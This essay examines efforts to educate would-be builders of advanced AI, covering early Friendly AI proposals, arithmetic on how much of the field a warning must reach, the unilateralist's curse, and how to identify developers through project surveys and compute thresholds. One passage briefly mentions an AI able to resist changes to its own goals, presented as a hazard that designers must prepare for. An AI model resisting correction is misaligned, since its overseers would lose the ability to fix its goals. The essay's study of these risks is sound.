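# Why educating the would-be builders of AI is hard

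## Who are the would-be builders of AI, and why try to educate them?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers think a carelessly built AGI could end human life, or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's prospects, and they call such a danger an existential risk. Over the past quarter-century they have proposed laws, treaties, technical safeguards and other measures to reduce it. One early proposal, simpler than most, is to find the people who might build AGI and teach them what could go wrong before they build it.

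A would-be builder is a person or group who might create advanced AI, on purpose or as a side effect of other work, whether or not they have started. The definition includes a company that has announced AGI as its goal, and also a graduate student whose software for a narrower job may one day work far better than planned.

A developer builds advanced AI by design if they aim to build it and succeed, and by accident if their system turns out to be more capable or less controllable than they expected. The two overlap, since a team can set out to build AGI, succeed, and be wrong about whether the system will follow instructions.

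Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, could revise its own rules of thumb. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) wrote that he thought the chance of runaway self-improvement was tiny. But it bothered him that nothing in Eurisko's design would have steered what followed if it had begun to improve itself rapidly, and that, as far as he knew, nobody had ever regarded it as a risk. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, took an alleged three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere seriously enough to write a paper about it. Lenat is roughly the kind of person the proposal is meant to educate, an able and well-meaning researcher who was not focused on the risk.

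A safety message can reach would-be builders of AI in two ways. A broadcast warning, such as a newspaper essay or an open letter, goes to the general public in the hope that some builders will hear it. Targeted education teaches safety to people chosen because they build AI or seem likely to, for example through a course for machine-learning students.

### What the proposal takes for granted

Teaching builders is worth the effort only if advanced AI can do great harm and the choices of the people who make it affect how much harm it does.

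Some researchers reject the first claim. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of the field's proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2014) argued that to ignore the subject altogether, a person would have to believe that AGI is very remote, that it poses no major risk, that nobody can do much useful work on the problem yet, or that it would not matter if AGI destroyed humanity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis has taken the last position, writing that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant in a galaxy of hundreds of billions of stars. The philosophers Alfred Nordmann and Daniel Dennett object instead that concern is scarce and nearer problems need it more.

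On the first belief, Sotala and Yampolskiy argued only that experts disagreed too widely about when AGI would arrive for anyone to be sure it was near or far off. They were more confident about the second, and thought that AGIs were very likely to gain great power and that human values were hard enough to specify that a powerful AGI could easily do immense damage. These arguments are about systems that did not exist when they wrote, and a reader who finds them weak will see little reason to educate the would-be builders of AI.

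The claim about makers' choices gets less attention, and it can fail even if AGI is as dangerous as its critics fear. Yampolskiy (2021), who thinks that denial of AI risk is scientifically unsound, concedes that nothing seems able to stop someone who designs a dangerous AI on purpose. Education can't stop that person, who already understands the danger and wants it. So the proposal rests on a guess that most dangerous builders will not intend harm. Yudkowsky (2003) stated this guess in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, a mailing-list reply to a critic, where he said that few people want to destroy the world on purpose and that the problem is people who do it by accident. He offered no evidence, though it is hard to think what evidence he could have offered. If he was right, most of the danger comes from people who would want to know about it.

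### Where the idea came from

Before 2000, writing about dangerous AI was mostly speculation about the machines themselves. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good at length. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could design even better machines. He thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, but he did not say who would make it docile.

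Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a safe advanced AI itself. The institute, called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2012, therefore began as one builder among others, and much of *Creating Friendly AI*, the nearly book-length text it published in June 2001, addresses a programmer at work. "Friendly AI" means a system whose actions benefit people and do not harm them, and the text sets out which parts of a Friendly design a project needs at each stage. For example, by the time an AI can resist changes to its own goals, it must already treat those goals as possibly mistaken and its programmers as a source of correction.

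Yudkowsky did not expect companies to match a non-profit's caution. He recommended that any firm seriously believing its system might one day surpass people add each structural safeguard one step before the system would need it. He suggested a "90/10" policy for the moral content, which meant implementing the 10% of the material that provides 90% of the benefit. He granted that no commercial system of April 2001 was likely to threaten humanity, but he wanted to keep the designs compatible with safeguards that later versions would require.

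The same document contains a plan for targeted education. The institute hoped to employ at least one "Friendship Evangelist" to help other AI projects with their safety design. This person would stay off the institute's own development team, and so could sign whatever secrecy agreements the other projects asked for. Yudkowsky, then the institute's only available expert, could not sign any because he expected to lead its own project. This detail shows how concretely he pictured the task, as somebody visiting the other builders one project at a time to help.

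Yudkowsky preferred persuading builders to having a government compel them, because he thought compulsion would fail. He compared it to a law requiring programmers to write modular code (code split into cleanly separated parts). Books and teachers can help a programmer who grasps the idea to do it better, but a law can at most force one who doesn't to write code that looks modular. He also doubted that a ban could hold while computers kept improving, and he noted that persuasion, unlike regulation, does some good before its supporters win any political power.

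The case for educating builders depends on safety taking little extra work. Yudkowsky predicted that even a project in a great hurry would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI, so a builder who took the advice would not fall behind one who ignored it. He thought this would no longer hold if there were enough computing power for crude methods, such as simulated evolution, to work as well as careful design. Safety would then become the main part of the work, and any project that skipped it would finish first. He wrote that humanity might get through that with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

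By 2003 Yudkowsky was asking much more of would-be builders. In a reply to a critic, he wrote that no guidelines he could produce would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the problem deeply enough to have written the same guidelines from scratch. He saw little or no hope for people who were vaguely interested and casually agreeable, unless something made them willing to give the subject substantial time. On this view, a warning is only the beginning of an education, and most people who agree with the warning have not had that education. Burden notes that Yudkowsky has since called most of his work from before 2002 obsolete, a period that includes *Creating Friendly AI*. Its designs matter little now, but later writers kept the idea that builders need teaching.

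Sotala and Yampolskiy argued that regulation might depend on educating the people who build AI. MIRI first published their survey itself in 2013, explaining that at 60 pages it was too long for a journal, but *Physica Scripta* published it in December 2014. Unlike Yudkowsky, Sotala and Yampolskiy broadly favoured regulation, though they were unsure which kind would work. They worried that rules may achieve nothing if developers follow only the letter of the law, and privately regard the rules as a nuisance and the fears behind them as overblown. Convincing governments might therefore not be enough, and the much larger group of people who work in the relevant fields might need convincing too. Sotala and Yampolskiy support this with reasoning rather than cases of failed regulation, and they say "may" and "might" throughout. If they are right, laws would not make education unnecessary, because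 the laws need it to work.

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) give the plainest account of what teaching can and cannot do. They distinguish local solutions, which make one particular AI safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI anywhere on Earth is dangerous. They sort global solutions mainly by how many advanced AIs there will be: none, because the world prevents them; one, which stops the rest; or many, which keep each other in check. Another group of solutions augments people or makes them part of the AI.

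Educating the would-be builders of AI is meant to make it more likely that the first AI is safe. Turchin and colleagues reason that the team with the best safety theory will probably not be the team that builds the first AI, so the safety team has to convince the builders to use its theory. MIRI's history supports their reasoning. It gave up its plan to build the first Friendly AI, which would not have depended on convincing other builders, and turned to safety research for others to use.

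Turchin and colleagues then list measures that may help, including promoting the idea of AI safety and "Friendly AI training for AI researchers", but say that these "do not guarantee good results". An earlier preprint, Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, has nearly the same list and caveat. The published version adds that helping others to build safely is a global solution if there are ways to reach all significant AI players. That is a demanding condition, and they do not say how anyone would meet it. They do suggest that selling safety tools, with training and customer support, might reach more builders than "just publishing a PDF with explanations".

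### How the expected builder changed

Who counts as a significant player has changed at least twice since 2001. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky expected a leading team to build AI first, because faster computers would lower the intelligence needed to create it until the best project at the time could succeed. If the leading countries banned AI while computers kept improving, it would come within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, and then of "a lone hacker in a basement", the figure people tend to remember from the early literature. Eventually, a system might become intelligent without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky wrote directly to members of small research and commercial teams in 2001.

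Hibbard, whose criticism Yudkowsky answered in 2003, had a different builder in mind. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) expected individual researchers to have the breakthrough ideas and wealthy organisations to end up with them. He thought the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers, not the five-thousand-dollar machines on researchers' desks. Corporations would give these AIs the goal of profit, and governments would give them the goal of power. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to teach researchers, because the researchers they teach may not make the decisions. Hibbard wanted a public movement and government regulation instead. Yudkowsky agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they might let people produce AI by brute force without understanding what they were doing.

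Hibbard better predicted who would own the machines. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, took off in 2012 and gave an advantage to those who could pay for computation. According to figures that Burden reproduces, the computation used to train leading systems doubled about every two years from 1960 to 2010, then every 5.7 months until around 2015, and about every 9.9 months after that. A small team cannot keep up with such growth for long. Well-funded laboratories became the expected builders, and safety advice was addressed to them. For example, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, addressed its work on safety practices to "AGI labs", though it said that most of the practices might suit other organisations too.

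Smaller builders could then return by using the laboratories' own products. A modern language model first goes through a long, expensive round of general training. Anyone with a copy can then adapt it to a new task far more quickly, or simply describe the task to it in words. Some laboratories keep their models private, while others publish the trained parameters as open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter. Independent developers, who build or modify AI systems outside large laboratories, can start from these models. AI agents, programs in which a model plans and carries out a task over many steps, also now do much of the coding.

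Yudkowsky expected cheap computing to let one person create AI from scratch. The independent developer of 2026 instead starts with a system that somebody else has paid to train, and decides what to change in it and what to connect it to. The laboratories still train the most capable models, so the would-be builders now include a small, rich, visible group at the laboratories and a much larger group of independent developers whom hardly anyone can see.

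### Finding them and being heard

Sending a single evangelist from project to project made some sense in 2001, but it makes much less sense now because many would-be builders are hard to find. A laboratory is easy to contact, but nobody has a list of the hobbyists, students and small companies who have downloaded a model, and even counts of the projects that openly pursue AGI are incomplete. Accidental builders are harder still to find, because they do not know that they belong on such a list. Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, has pointed out that no clear line divides ordinary AI from AGI and that attempts to draw one have failed.

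The appeal of a broadcast warning is that it needs no list of recipients. But it has to compete with every other message its audience gets that day, most of them about something nearer and more certain. Accidental builders are a problem here too, because someone who does not think of their work as building advanced AI can hear the warning, agree with it, and conclude that it is meant for somebody else.

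How much these failures matter depends on what the warning is supposed to achieve. Yudkowsky later sorted safety plans by whether they need cooperation from everyone, from most people, or from only one capable group. If a single careless builder is enough to cause disaster, persuading nine builders in ten won't prevent it. But if one careful group can make the world safe by building AI first, the warning may only need to reach that group.

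## How many builders does a warning have to reach?

In a draft chapter on AI for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) sorted safety plans by how many people they need. Unanimous plans need everyone, majoritarian plans need most people, and local plans need one capable group. For example, one group can speed up a useful technology by itself, but slowing a dangerous technology takes a majority, and abandoning it altogether tends to take everybody.

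Yudkowsky thought that strategies that need every builder to cooperate were impossible. If one badly made AI could destroy humanity, and no well-made AI could stop people from building more bad ones, then building AIs would be like dealing cards from a deck, and sooner or later somebody would deal the ace of clubs, the fatal AI. A builder who limited their own AI wouldn't help, because nobody else would have to accept the limit. Yudkowsky thought humanity would be doomed in such a world, but he also thought such a world was unlikely.

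Yudkowsky argues that a majoritarian strategy fails if a single defector can cause a global catastrophe. Before nuclear and biological weapons, most people cooperated with society, and the rest could not do damage on a global scale. If AI is like that, it may be enough for most AIs to be safe. Few researchers want to build a dangerous AI, so once somebody knows how to build a safe one, others will copy it, and the law can penalise those who cause damage. Even then, Yudkowsky warned that a political movement takes decades, and that history books dwell on the few movements that achieved anything.

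He also wrote that people cannot choose whether a lone defector has this power, any more than they can choose the speed of light. This seems too strong. The damage one defector can do depends partly on who can buy the necessary computers, how well other people defend their systems, and how quickly anyone notices. Governments and companies can change all of these, but someone planning a course or an open letter mostly can't, and has to take the defector's power more or less as given.

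Local strategies make sense if there is a first-mover effect, meaning that the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence largely determines what happens afterwards. Humans were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms, yet ended up with all the technology. If AI works the same way, only one team has to build a safe AI, but it must succeed on the first try and before anyone less careful finishes. Yudkowsky thought a sharp jump in intelligence was most likely, though he admitted he could not calculate this. He preferred to plan for a jump because plans for slow-growing AI fail catastrophically if a jump comes, whereas the technical work done to prepare for one is useful either way. The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor (2008) found some of his claims about the speed of a takeover implausible, but noted that the argument only requires whoever is first to have an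 important advantage.

Educating builders can fall into any of the three classes. If one careless builder can ruin everything, persuading people not to build is a unanimous strategy, and Yudkowsky's objection applies in full. If careless builders do only limited harm, education is a majoritarian strategy, and it succeeds if it reaches most of them. If the first advanced AI decides the outcome, education can be a local strategy aimed at the team that will finish first. The teacher then has to guess correctly which team that is, and has to do more than frighten it, because if the leading team stops out of fear, another team takes the lead.

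### The arithmetic of coverage

Suppose there are N would-be builders, and each independently has a probability p of going ahead unsafely. Any one of them holds back with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so all of them hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Now suppose that a warning reaches a share r of the builders, which is its coverage, and dissuades a share q of those it reaches. It dissuades a share rq of all builders. If the people it dissuades are no different from the rest, the average builder now goes ahead with probability p(1 − rq), and the chance that at least one does is

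1 − (1 − p(1 − rq))^N

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured p. If 1,000 builders each have a 1% chance of going ahead unsafely, the chance that at least one does is above 99.9% without a warning. An extraordinarily successful warning, which reaches 90% of the builders and dissuades 90% of those, lowers this only to about 85%. Getting it below 10% requires an rq of about 99%, which could mean reaching 99.5% of the builders and dissuading 99.5% of those.

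If five large laboratories each have a 20% chance of going ahead unsafely, the chance that at least one does is 67%. The same 90% coverage and 90% persuasion lower it to about 18%. Raising rq, the product of coverage and persuasion, to 90% brings it below 10%.

The crowd is a harder case partly because of its size and partly because each member's chance of going ahead is not low enough to offset that size. The 1,000 builders would make ten unsafe attempts on average (1,000 × 0.01), while the five laboratories would make one (5 × 0.2). If each member of the crowd had only a 0.1% chance of going ahead, the crowd would also make one unsafe attempt on average, and the warning would work about as well on it as on the laboratories. A warning that dissuades 81% of builders divides the expected number of unsafe attempts by about five. This would reduce the laboratories' average from one to 0.19,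 which is fairly safe, but the crowd's average would only fall from ten to 1.9, which is still too high to be fairly safe.

Chance that at least one builder goes ahead unsafely (illustrative):

| Warning | 1,000 builders, 1% each | 1,000 builders, 0.1% each | 5 builders, 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.9% | 63% | 67% |
| Reaches 50%, dissuades 50% of those | over 99.9% | 53% | 56% |
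| Reaches 90%, dissuades 90% of those | 85% | 17% | 18% |
| Reaches 99%, dissuades 99% of those | 18% | 2% | 2% |

For the crowd with a 1% chance each, a campaign that reaches half of the builders and dissuades half of those achieves almost nothing. Nearly all the benefit comes from persuading the last builders, who are probably the hardest to find.

The number of builders can also grow. In the published chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky's "nightmare scenario" was a world with a catalogue of mature, powerful and publicly available AI techniques that people could combine into a dangerous AI but not into a safe one. Public techniques let more people try. If the number of builders grows fivefold and each is as likely as before to go ahead, the growth cancels nearly everything the 90% warning achieved.

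### Where the formula misleads

The builders who are hardest to persuade may also be the most likely to build. Yudkowsky thought that by far the greatest danger of AI was that people conclude too early that they understand it. He argued that not knowing how to make an AI friendly isn't deadly if you know that you don't know, but that wrongly believing the AI will be friendly is dangerous. Someone with that belief has less reason to hesitate or to listen to a warning.

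Suppose the 1,000 builders consist of 900 cautious people and 100 confident ones, and the confident ones account for half of the ten expected unsafe attempts. If a warning dissuades 810 of the cautious builders and none of the confident ones, it has dissuaded 81% of all builders. But the chance that at least one builder makes an unsafe attempt is above 99%, compared with the 85% that the simple formula gave.

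Builders also influence one another, which can help. If a safety norm had an 81% chance of taking hold among all 1,000 builders and a 19% chance of taking hold among none, the average builder would be as likely to be dissuaded as before. But the chance of an unsafe attempt would be about 19% instead of 85%, because either all of the builders would hold back or none would. Real norms are never that complete, but changing what a whole field regards as normal may still reduce the risk more than persuading the same share of its members one at a time.

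The figures so far are for unsafe attempts, not catastrophes. Many attempts will fail, and others will do only local harm. If one unsafe attempt in ten causes a global catastrophe, the crowd with a 1% chance each faces the same danger as the crowd with a 0.1% chance each, and the 90% warning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 63% to 17%. Someone who finds the most alarming claims about AI implausible should therefore see more value in a warning that misses some builders.

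Delay is also valuable. If the ten unsafe attempts would come at random over twenty years, the average wait for the first is two years. Dissuading 81% of builders lengthens that wait to about ten and a half years. Somebody will probably still go ahead eventually, but other people will have had, on average, over eight more years to work on safety or pass laws.

Yudkowsky might have replied that a delay is not a solution. He compared humanity to a person who doesn't age, and who could live for a million years only by cutting the yearly chance of a fatal accident to nearly zero. A fairly careful person would last longer than a careless one, but not a million years. The coverage formula applies here too, with years in place of builders. But he also thought that the most dangerous period could end if someone built a safe AI. A delay that lasts until then could be as good as a permanent solution,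 though if nobody uses the time, the delay is worth little more than the extra years.

### Why well-meaning builders go ahead

A careful, well-meaning builder can still go ahead with something harmful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagined a group of people, any of whom could take a step that affects everyone. Each wants to take it only if it would do good overall, and each estimates its value with some error. Because any one of them can act alone, the outcome depends on the highest estimate, even if everyone else holds back. The larger the group, the further that estimate tends to be above the true value. They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much.

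In their model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if the step does harm. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and F(x) is the probability that the error is no larger than x. An agent wrongly thinks a harmful step is beneficial if the error is larger than −V, so p = 1 − F(−V). The chance that at least one of N agents makes this mistake is 1 − F(−V)^N, which is the coverage formula with p derived from the distribution of errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

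Teaching could help by making the estimates more accurate. If it halved the standard deviation of the errors, the chance with four agents would fall from about 50% to about 9%, but with 1,000 agents it would stay close to 100%.

Australia's rabbits are one of the clearer historical cases. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, and in 1859 a grazier named Thomas Austin did. He reportedly said that "a few rabbits could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Austin resembles the accidental builder because he meant well but misjudged the consequences of something others had chosen not to do or had never considered.

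Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", which says that people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone enough that the group no longer acts too often. They can try to do this by sharing evidence and reasoning until they agree. But communication takes time, the evidence may itself be dangerous to spread, and people often still disagree after hearing all the arguments. They may also be unable to identify one another, as is usually the case with independent developers.

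An agent can also correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if all the others have decided against acting, so before acting it should consider what their restraint suggests about its own estimate. Sensible bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth. In one of the paper's examples, where the true value and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1, each agent should act only on an estimate above 0.54 if there are two agents, and above 1 if there are four. The correction requires some idea of how many other agents there are, and Bostrom and colleagues doubted that people could usually reason this way.

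Alternatively, people can keep their own opinion and leave the decision to the group. American microbiologists did this in mid-1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference produced guidelines in February 1975. If a group can't hold a vote, each member can imagine one and follow the likely result. Deferring to national law is less reliable, because the country with the most favourable view of the step may permit it even if no other country would.

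These remedies would be more stable if nobody had a reason to abandon them. In *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2012) showed that for identical agents the best strategies are also Nash equilibria, so no agent gains by abandoning them if the others don't. But would-be builders are not identical, and some want money or fame as well as the common good.

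The imagined vote and the private correction are the most useful remedies to teach, because they can work for people who will never meet. A builder can learn to ask why others who could have taken the same step did not. This lesson is easier to accept than a forecast of catastrophe, and it applies even if the builder is right that most warnings are exaggerated. But it works only if builders recognise that they are in such a situation, and accidental builders generally don't.

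An online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, objects that history does not support the principle of conformity, as Bostrom and colleagues concede. People who defied their contemporaries brought about a good deal of progress. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and a vote among those with access to the documents would presumably have stopped him. Bostrom and colleagues replied that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them towards a better level of independence.

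The first reply is only a guess, and the second leaves open the possibility that the curse did more good than harm. A better answer for AI is that humanity survived every one of the historical failures, so a good average across those gambles is a poor guide to one that could end in extinction.

### When reaching the leaders is enough

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they contributed to it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that individual contributions can combine in different ways. With a weakest-link good, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution. If each family on an island maintains its own stretch of a sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether the island floods. With a best-shot good, everyone gets as much as the largest contribution, as when one laboratory discovers a vaccine that everybody can use. *From weakest-link to best-shot*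 (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his 1983 paper, gives the weakest-link rule as X = min(x_i) and the best-shot rule as X = max(x_i), where X is the amount available to society and x_i is person i's contribution.

If any careless builder can cause a catastrophe, AI safety is a weakest-link good and the coverage formula applies. Reaching the leaders is enough only if nobody else can build anything as dangerous. Safety then still depends on the least careful builder, but a warning has to reach only five builders instead of 1,000. Once others can do what the leaders do now, a warning has to reach them too.

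If one team's safe AI can protect everyone, safety is a best-shot good, and it hardly matters how many other builders a warning misses. This is when Yudkowsky's local strategy works. The search for a vaccine is similar, except that a vaccine is still useful if it comes second, while a safe AI may not be if an unsafe one has already done its damage.

Some goods fall in between. Hirshleifer described goods for which every contribution counts but the smallest count most. Cornes (2007) studied these "weaker-link" goods along with "better-shot" goods, which lie towards the other extreme. AI safety could well be a weaker-link good. A careless small developer might do serious harm without ending the world, in which case each additional careful builder would make everyone somewhat safer. Education would then belong in Yudkowsky's majoritarian class, where good but incomplete coverage is worth having.

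How contributions combine also affects whether people contribute at all. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested the theoretical prediction that free riding, or relying on others to contribute, is least common with weakest-link goods and most common with best-shot goods. Their experiments, in which players moved in turn, strongly confirmed it. So even though best-shot safety requires a warning to reach few builders, each leading laboratory may leave the work to another.

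Weakest-link safety looks better in this respect, but perhaps only in small groups. In Hirshleifer's two-person case, neither person wants to contribute more than the other, because anything extra is wasted. One builder among 1,000 who feels sure that somebody else will be careless may decide that their own precautions are wasted too. Telling a large audience that one careless builder could doom everyone might therefore discourage the people who were inclined to take care. They have more reason to act if the warning is about the harm their own system could do.

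## Can the people who might build advanced AI be identified?

Targeted education needs a list of people to teach. Someone compiling one can look for groups that say they are building AGI, groups with enough computing power to build it, or people who publish and download AI models.

### Declared aims

The simplest search is for people who say they are building AGI. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, tried to list all their projects and found 45 active ones in 30 countries. Baum used only openly published information and called the figure a lower bound.

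Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, searched more widely. They read the latest three years of the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They also ran keyword searches on Google, on the company database Crunchbase and on GitHub, where programmers share code. They counted a project as active if it had published any update in the past three years, even a blog post, and found 72 active projects in 37 countries.

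Most of the increase came from better searching. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the new methods to 2017, they found 70 projects active that year, so the first survey had found at most 64% of the active projects. These would-be builders were the easiest to find because they had announced their work. A teacher who contacted everyone on the 2017 list would still have missed at least 25 projects. The 2020 figure is also a lower bound, since the searches were mostly in English and could not find secret work.

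The list included people worth teaching, because most of the 72 projects did no work on safety and some openly dismissed the subject. But publicly claiming to build AGI is weak evidence of actually building it. The 2020 survey found many projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it, and it counted them separately. Even among the 72, the largest projects had over 100 times as many full-time staff as the smallest.

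The survey's biggest gap is the groups that worked only on deep learning and related techniques, which Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately left out unless the groups explicitly said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one at a time, and including them would have shown only that a lot of people were doing deep learning. Leaving them out was sensible for a survey, but it makes the result a poor list of would-be builders, because today's leading systems all came out of deep learning. The survey did include OpenAI and DeepMind, which had declared their aims, and ranked them among the four largest projects. The other two, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain, simulated brains and never produced a leading AI system.

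DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, shows how such a list can miss a major builder. The survey's 72 projects in 2020 included the research laboratories of Baidu and Tencent, which were obvious places to look in China, but DeepSeek did not exist yet. High-Flyer, a hedge fund that used machine learning to trade, set it up in 2023. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that two years later DeepSeek's R1 was the most downloaded recent model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models. DeepSeek's own account received 9.6% of all downloads of models created in the year to August 2025.

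Once DeepSeek had started, it was open about wanting to build AGI, so a 2024 survey of declared aims would probably have listed it. By then it had a team, a plan and a parent company funding both, and a warning would have had to change people's minds rather than inform them. The best time to teach its future staff was while they were still working on something else, but no such survey would have found them then.

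Following people instead of projects would help in some cases. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is not on the 2020 list either, but former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, so a course at OpenAI a year earlier would have reached many of its founders. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of their projects were connected through shared staff or parent organisations. Tracking those connections would reveal new groups that split off from old ones, but not a hedge fund that started working on AI.

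### Computing power

High-Flyer might have been easier to find through its hardware, since it had already built a large computing cluster for its trading models. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, became a popular marker for similar reasons. Developers have to plan it in advance, it requires expensive chips, and it gives some indication of what the model will be able to do, whatever the developers' stated goals.

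Training compute also used to predict capability fairly well. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, explains that when the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training, the long first round of general training, accounted for 90–99% of a model's compute. More compute meant a larger model and more data, which usually produced a more capable system. The Act therefore imposes extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends such thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models deserve evaluations and risk assessments. A teacher could use them in the same way to decide which developers to contact first.

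The link between compute and capability has since weakened. Laboratories now get much of their progress from later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pre-training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was stronger than the company's o3 after pre-training, but scored 137 on the same index, while o3 scored 149. The scores came from different test set-ups, so the exact gaps mean little, but a regulator who looked only at pre-training would have ranked GPT-4.5 and o3 in the wrong order.

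The largest training runs also stopped growing at the rate people expected. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each major GPT model before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much compute as the previous one. GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue the pattern, but OpenAI used less.

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these were among the most capable models in the world when they came out. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a legal threshold of 10^26 could therefore miss capable models, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25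 for large developers, which it expects to constrain it more than most of its competitors.

Even close observers had guessed wrong. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI companies' hardware, had put the initial training of one series of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the news very bad for most of the proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computers. In reply, Nesov considered what would follow if the true figure were a quarter of his estimate. He also pointed out that the disclosure covered only "most" models, so the very largest could have used more than 10^26. If an expert can be wrong by a factor of three or four about a famous company, estimates for an obscure one will be worse.

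### How fast the threshold loses its meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. To measure how fast this happens, researchers need a scale of capability that works across many years. Individual tests don't provide one because models soon score near the maximum. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and tests on a single scale. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models and tests that link them. Epoch AI combined the resulting scores with data on training compute and estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold every year.

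Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which studied the cost of running models rather than training them, found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* instead tracked the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and estimated that the compute needed fell about sixtyfold a year. A commenter objected that this result depends heavily on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Wasteful models are easy to improve on, so MIRI's figure is probably too high for progress among efficient developers, though it may be roughly right for someone trying to match a wasteful model.

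If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, a thousandfold fall takes log(1000)/log(g) years. The table shows this time for the different estimates, including the tenfold rate that Epoch AI considers possible.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 3 years |
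| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.7 years |

At the sixfold rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations, the American-style threshold, would need only 10^25, the European one, after about 15 months. Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog in March 2025. If it cost $30 million, and costs fell in line with the sixfold estimate, an equally good model would cost a thousandth as much to train by early 2029, even if chips became no cheaper. That is $30,000, less than many hobbyists spend on a car.

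This calculation may be too simple. Epoch AI warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the answer by nearly a factor of ten. It also suspects that much of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. A single blog post can spread an algorithm, but if a laboratory keeps its data to itself, outsiders will not improve as fast as the laboratory does.

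Kaplan's disclosure also doesn't enable just anyone to train a leading model. A single graphics card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would take more than 30,000 years to perform 10^26. Training at that scale still requires thousands of chips, a lot of electricity and a supplier for both. So searching for compute is still a decent way to find organisations that train large models from scratch.

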